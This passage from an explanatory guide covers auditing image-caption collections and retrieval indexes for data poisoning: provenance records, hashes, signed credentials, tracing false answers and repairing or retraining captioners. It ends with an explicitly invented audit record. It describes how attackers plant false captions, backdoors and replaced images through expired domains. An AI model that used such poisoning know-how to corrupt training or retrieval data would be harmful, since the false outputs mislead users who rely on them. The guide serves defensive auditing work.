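Dates can reveal false pairs that arrived together and images that changed after collection. Because images often change for harmless reasons, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In CC3M, only one domain with more than ten images met both conditions, and its new owner was serving advertisements. An exact comparison of the files added two more domains, but their registrations had merely lapsed and the owners had re-encoded the images. In an operator's own store, the auditor should sample entries separately by arrival date and by date of last edit.

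Some of the sample should still come from the whole collection at random, because an attack may affect a subject that nobody thought to check. Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate.

### Records that make a caption traceable

An auditor can use a few records, including a hash (or fingerprint) of the image file, to reconstruct how a caption came to be false.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
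|---|---|
| Hash of the original image file | Check whether the image has changed since it arrived |
| Source address or account, and time of arrival | Find other items from the same source and period |
| Exact version of the captioner | Find every caption that a faulty captioner wrote |
| Prompt and settings | Run the captioner again under the same conditions |
| Original text, including alt text and the captioner's first output | Tell a captioning error from a later edit |
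| Later edits, with the editor, the time and the old text | Find who made the change and restore the caption |

Suppose the index gives the extinguisher's inspection date as November 2026. If the date in the captioner's first output was in March, somebody edited the text later. If the first output already had the November date and the image's hash matches, either the photograph showed a false date when it was received or the captioner misread it.

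An attacker who can edit these records can hide the change. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed database where people can add entries but can't alter existing ones. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The supplier signs the original data, and whoever changes it later signs the new version. A permanently cropped or resized image gets a new entry. Before each training run, the operator checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database.

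### Hashes and data that changes after collection

With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, a matching hash shows that a file is byte-for-byte identical to the one somebody hashed earlier. It doesn't show that the earlier file was trustworthy, because someone may have altered it before publication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) makes this point in joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, updated in March 2026.

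Operators should therefore compute hashes when they collect the images. The COYO-700M dataset took nearly a year to build, and Carlini and colleagues found that by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains. An attacker could have bought those domains for less than $1,000 in total and replaced the images, so a hash first computed that day might have been taken from a replacement instead of the original.

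A hash also reveals changes only to the data it was computed from. One version of LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's address and caption, which would reveal an edited caption but not a replaced image. An operator needs hashes of both the image and the text, and has to check them. Two older face datasets included image hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs included a check for them.

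For datasets that list web addresses, the NSA guidance tells curators to publish a hash of every file, download the files again from time to time, and remove any that have changed or mark them for review. It tells users to check each hash on download and discard any file that doesn't match.

This rule stops an attacker from replacing images unnoticed, but it can also discard most of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many websites resize or re-encode images for ordinary reasons, which changes their hashes. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same after small changes, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a false image to match it. If the original files are still available, an operator can avoid both problems by using them instead of downloading the images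 again.

For material crawled from the open web, where nobody has a trusted original, the guidance suggests accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. This would make an attack harder, but it would exclude photographs that appear in only one place, such as a property company's pictures of its own extinguishers. A false pair that had been copied to many sites could still pass.

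The guidance also distinguishes poisoning from data drift, the ordinary change in a system's inputs over time, by how quickly performance changes. Gradual changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This test is weak for captions because a captioner upgrade can also cause an abrupt change, and an attack can leave measured performance almost unchanged, as Shadowcast did with general benchmark scores.

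The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that operators should keep outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it. They should also protect the trusted data they use for comparison, since the comparison is worthless if an attacker has altered both sets.

### What signed provenance proves

Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition called C2PA, attach a signed history to an image. A camera or editing program records statements about the file, such as when the picture was taken or how it was edited, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the record. A checking program can confirm that neither the picture nor the record has changed since signing, and that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list.

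None of this proves that the statements are true. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a statement can come from the signer or from material that the program merely gathered while making the record. The record can include ordinary photo metadata, which may contain a caption. If a supplier falsely writes "last inspected November 2026" there before signing, that caption gets the same protection as a true one. A genuine, unedited photograph can also show a false tag.

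The signature on an image doesn't cover a caption that the operator's model writes later and stores in an index, so the operator has to hash or sign that text separately. The operator should also check the image's credentials as soon as it arrives, because resizing it in software that doesn't support the standard can remove the credentials or leave them no longer matching the image.

Missing credentials are weak evidence of tampering because the standard is optional and anyone can remove the record. An invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture can sometimes be used to find a stored copy of the record. The record can also be incomplete. If somebody crops a photograph in a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop may go unrecorded, and the next signature added to the file implicitly covers it.

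Signing devices can fail too. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that in September 2025, Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to put a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. An audit record should therefore name the checking program and trust list, and state whether the program checked for revoked certificates.

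### Tracing a false answer to a stored caption

A false answer from a search system is fairly easy to trace, because only a few entries reached the answering model. The auditor reruns the logged question, leaving out a different entry each time. If the answer changes from "November 2026" to "March 2026" only when the third entry is missing, that entry probably caused the error. If two entries contain the same false date, removing either one may not change the answer, so the auditor should also test each entry alone.

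*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) automated a finer version of this test. Their program hides parts of the retrieved text and reruns the logged prompt to find the words responsible. In tests with five types of poisoning attack and six models, it gave the best overall balance between finding the false words and not flagging too much other text.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which uses a language model to identify the texts behind a false answer. Across three attacks and three datasets, it classified over 97.4% of texts correctly, wrongly flagging fewer than 2.7% of clean texts and missing fewer than 3.2% of poisoned ones. At a 2.7% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about five of 200 clean entries.

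RAGForensics works only after somebody has doubted an answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which looks for suspicious answers in the retrieved texts without being told which answer is false. TRACE detected poisoning better and took less time per question than the researchers' own version of RAGForensics.

These tests used text, not image captions. The same approach should work with captions, but if the answering model also receives the image, the auditor has to remove the image and its caption separately. The log must contain the full prompt, the retrieved entries in order and the exact model version. An AI system may still answer differently when all of these are the same, so the auditor should run each version of the test several times. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency,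 identified this variation as an obstacle to investigating incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

If the captioner itself has learned a false association, the cause may be any of millions of training pairs. One way to rank them is to estimate how much each pair pushed the model towards the false output. *UTrace* (2024) describes a method called TracInCP, which in simplified form computes

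influence of z on q = Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(z) · gₜ(q)

Here z is a training pair and q is the suspicious image with its false caption. The gradient gₜ lists how much the model's error on an item changes with each weight at saved point t in training, and ηₜ is the size of the training step. A large positive result means training on z also made the false caption more likely.

Suppose a model has two weights, one saved point and a step size of 1. The false caption has the gradient (2, 1). A planted pair with the gradient (3, 1) has an influence of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, while a true pair with the gradient (−1, 2) has an influence of 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The auditor would inspect the planted pair first.

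This requires saved versions of the model or saved gradients. With saved gradients, the trace can work even if the training data is no longer available. However, *UTrace* identifies low poisoning rates as an obstacle for existing methods. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two other tracing methods, one of which repeatedly groups the training examples and discards those that seem harmless. Both did less well on unbalanced data, where some subjects are much more common than others, as in most web image collections.

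*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) reports that developers of code-completion models don't keep the gradients. An operator who buys a captioner is unlikely to get them either. These methods also usually start from a wrong class label, so an auditor would have to choose which words of a false caption to trace. It may be more practical to search the training data for the false phrase and for images like the misdescribed one, then sample from both sets of results.

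### Repairing the captions and the index

The operator should save a copy of the affected entries, logs and model versions before changing anything, since the repair may otherwise destroy the evidence. The work then follows five steps:

1. Isolate the source. The operator suspends the account or web address and keeps all its entries out of search, including those that look correct. The records should also show which resized copies, captions and training sets came from it.

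2. Write new captions from the original files with a different model. The operator checks each file against its earliest hash and compares the new caption with the old one. A person reads any fact that could cause harm if wrong.

3. Rebuild the index. Correcting the text isn't enough if the search still uses the old caption's embedding or a saved answer. It is safest to build a new index from the corrected records and then search it for the false phrase.

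4. Decide whether any model trained on the false captions needs retraining.

5. Rerun the tests that failed. The operator uses the same questions, images and scoring rules, and repeats the tests on clean items in case the repair has damaged normal performance.

Re-captioning doesn't correct every kind of alteration.

| What the attacker changed | What a new caption does | What else the repair needs |
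|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Replaces the false caption | Tighter control over who can edit captions |
| Pixels | May be correct, unless the perturbation also misleads the new model | An earlier copy of the image, or captions from several altered copies |
| Visible words or details in the picture | Usually repeats the falsehood | Another photograph or an outside record |
| The old captioner's training data | Is correct if the new model hasn't learned the same association | New captions for every image that the old model described |

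If the repeat test runs for 30 trials without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the operator needs 299 trials without a failure.

### Deciding whether to retrain a model

Removing an entry from an index stops the search from returning it, but a trained model keeps what it has learned. The operator first checks whether any model was trained on the false captions, then tests any such model for the false association on new images. The simplest repair is usually to restore an unaffected earlier version, if one exists.

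Retraining works best when the operator has found all the false pairs. If these make up a share p of the training data and the operator finds and removes a fraction α of them, about (1 − α) × p remains. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the data used to train image classifiers. They then removed 80% of the manipulated items, which left about 0.2% of the data false, and retrained from scratch, but the harmful effects remained.

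TraceGuard, a filter by Li, Xiao and colleagues, missed some of the poisoned image-caption pairs. Removing a whole suspect source and retraining is therefore often safer than removing only the known false pairs, although it also discards clean data.

An operator can roughly estimate α by searching for false pairs with two unrelated methods. If a filter finds 80, reviewers find 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 50/40 = 100. Together the two methods have found 90 of those 100, so α is about 0.9. The true α is lower if both methods tend to miss the same pairs.

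Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen data without full retraining. Goel and colleagues found that one of them, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified, but substantially lowered the model's overall accuracy. It failed completely when labels were swapped between two classes, such as cats and dogs, which more closely resembles captions that confuse extinguishers with bicycles. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on this method for backdoors, in tests where the number of identified poisoned images ranged from one to all of them.

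Knowing every poisoned item doesn't guarantee that unlearning will work either. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods using the full list of poisoned items. None could remove the effects of all the attacks tested on image classifiers and language models, and they concluded that the methods currently offer little benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied greatly with the attack and its setting. One method could no longer maintain normal accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

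Pawelczyk and colleagues also developed a way to check whether unlearning has worked. Before training, the developer adds known random noise to some images and keeps a copy of it. After unlearning those images, they compute

I = (g · ξ) / (ε × |g|)

where ξ is the noise added to an image, ε is its strength and g shows how the model's error changes with each pixel of the clean version. If the model has forgotten the noise, the values of I average about zero. A clearly higher average shows that traces remain. The check needs only one training run, but an operator can't add it after discovering an attack.

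None of these unlearning studies tested a captioner. If the false data entered during a short round of fine-tuning, going back to the earlier model and repeating that round with clean data is probably cheaper and safer than unlearning. If it entered during the original training, an operator who can't afford to retrain may have to replace the captioner.

### A sample audit record

This record is for an invented archive, and all its figures are invented.

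| Item | Alder Quay Photo Archive, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Collection | 180,000 photographs of buildings and equipment from 96 supplier accounts |
| System | Captioner A, version 2.1, prompt 14. The assistant receives captions only |
| Incident | On 3 November, a tenant reported a false inspection date for a fire extinguisher. The assistant said November 2026, but the tag says March 2026 |
| Trace | The search returned five entries. Removing the third restored the right answer in all ten runs. Its image hash matched, but account C-17 had changed the date in the caption on 29 October |
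| Human review | 59 captions from each of 12 safety subjects, 708 in total: 671 true, 24 false, 13 impossible to tell. Eight of the false captions had the same wrong month, and C-17 had edited all eight |
| Review of the source | C-17 had edited 412 captions, and 137 of them were false |
| Captions and index | Staff saved the evidence and suspended C-17 on 4 November. Captioner B described the 412 original files, and a person read every inspection tag. Staff rebuilt the index on 9 November |
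| Trained models | The search model had trained on the false captions on 1 November. Staff withdrew it and restored the October version |
| Repeat tests | False answers to 60 questions about the altered entries fell from 44 to 0. Correct answers to 200 other questions changed from 182 to 181 |
| Remaining risks | In a pixel test, captioner B described the attacker's target in 41 of 100 images. For 22,000 older photographs, no hash exists from the time of arrival |
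| Decision | The assistant may answer general questions. A person must read the tag before it gives an inspection date |
| Next audit | February 2027, or sooner if the captioner or image processing changes. The archive manager is responsible |
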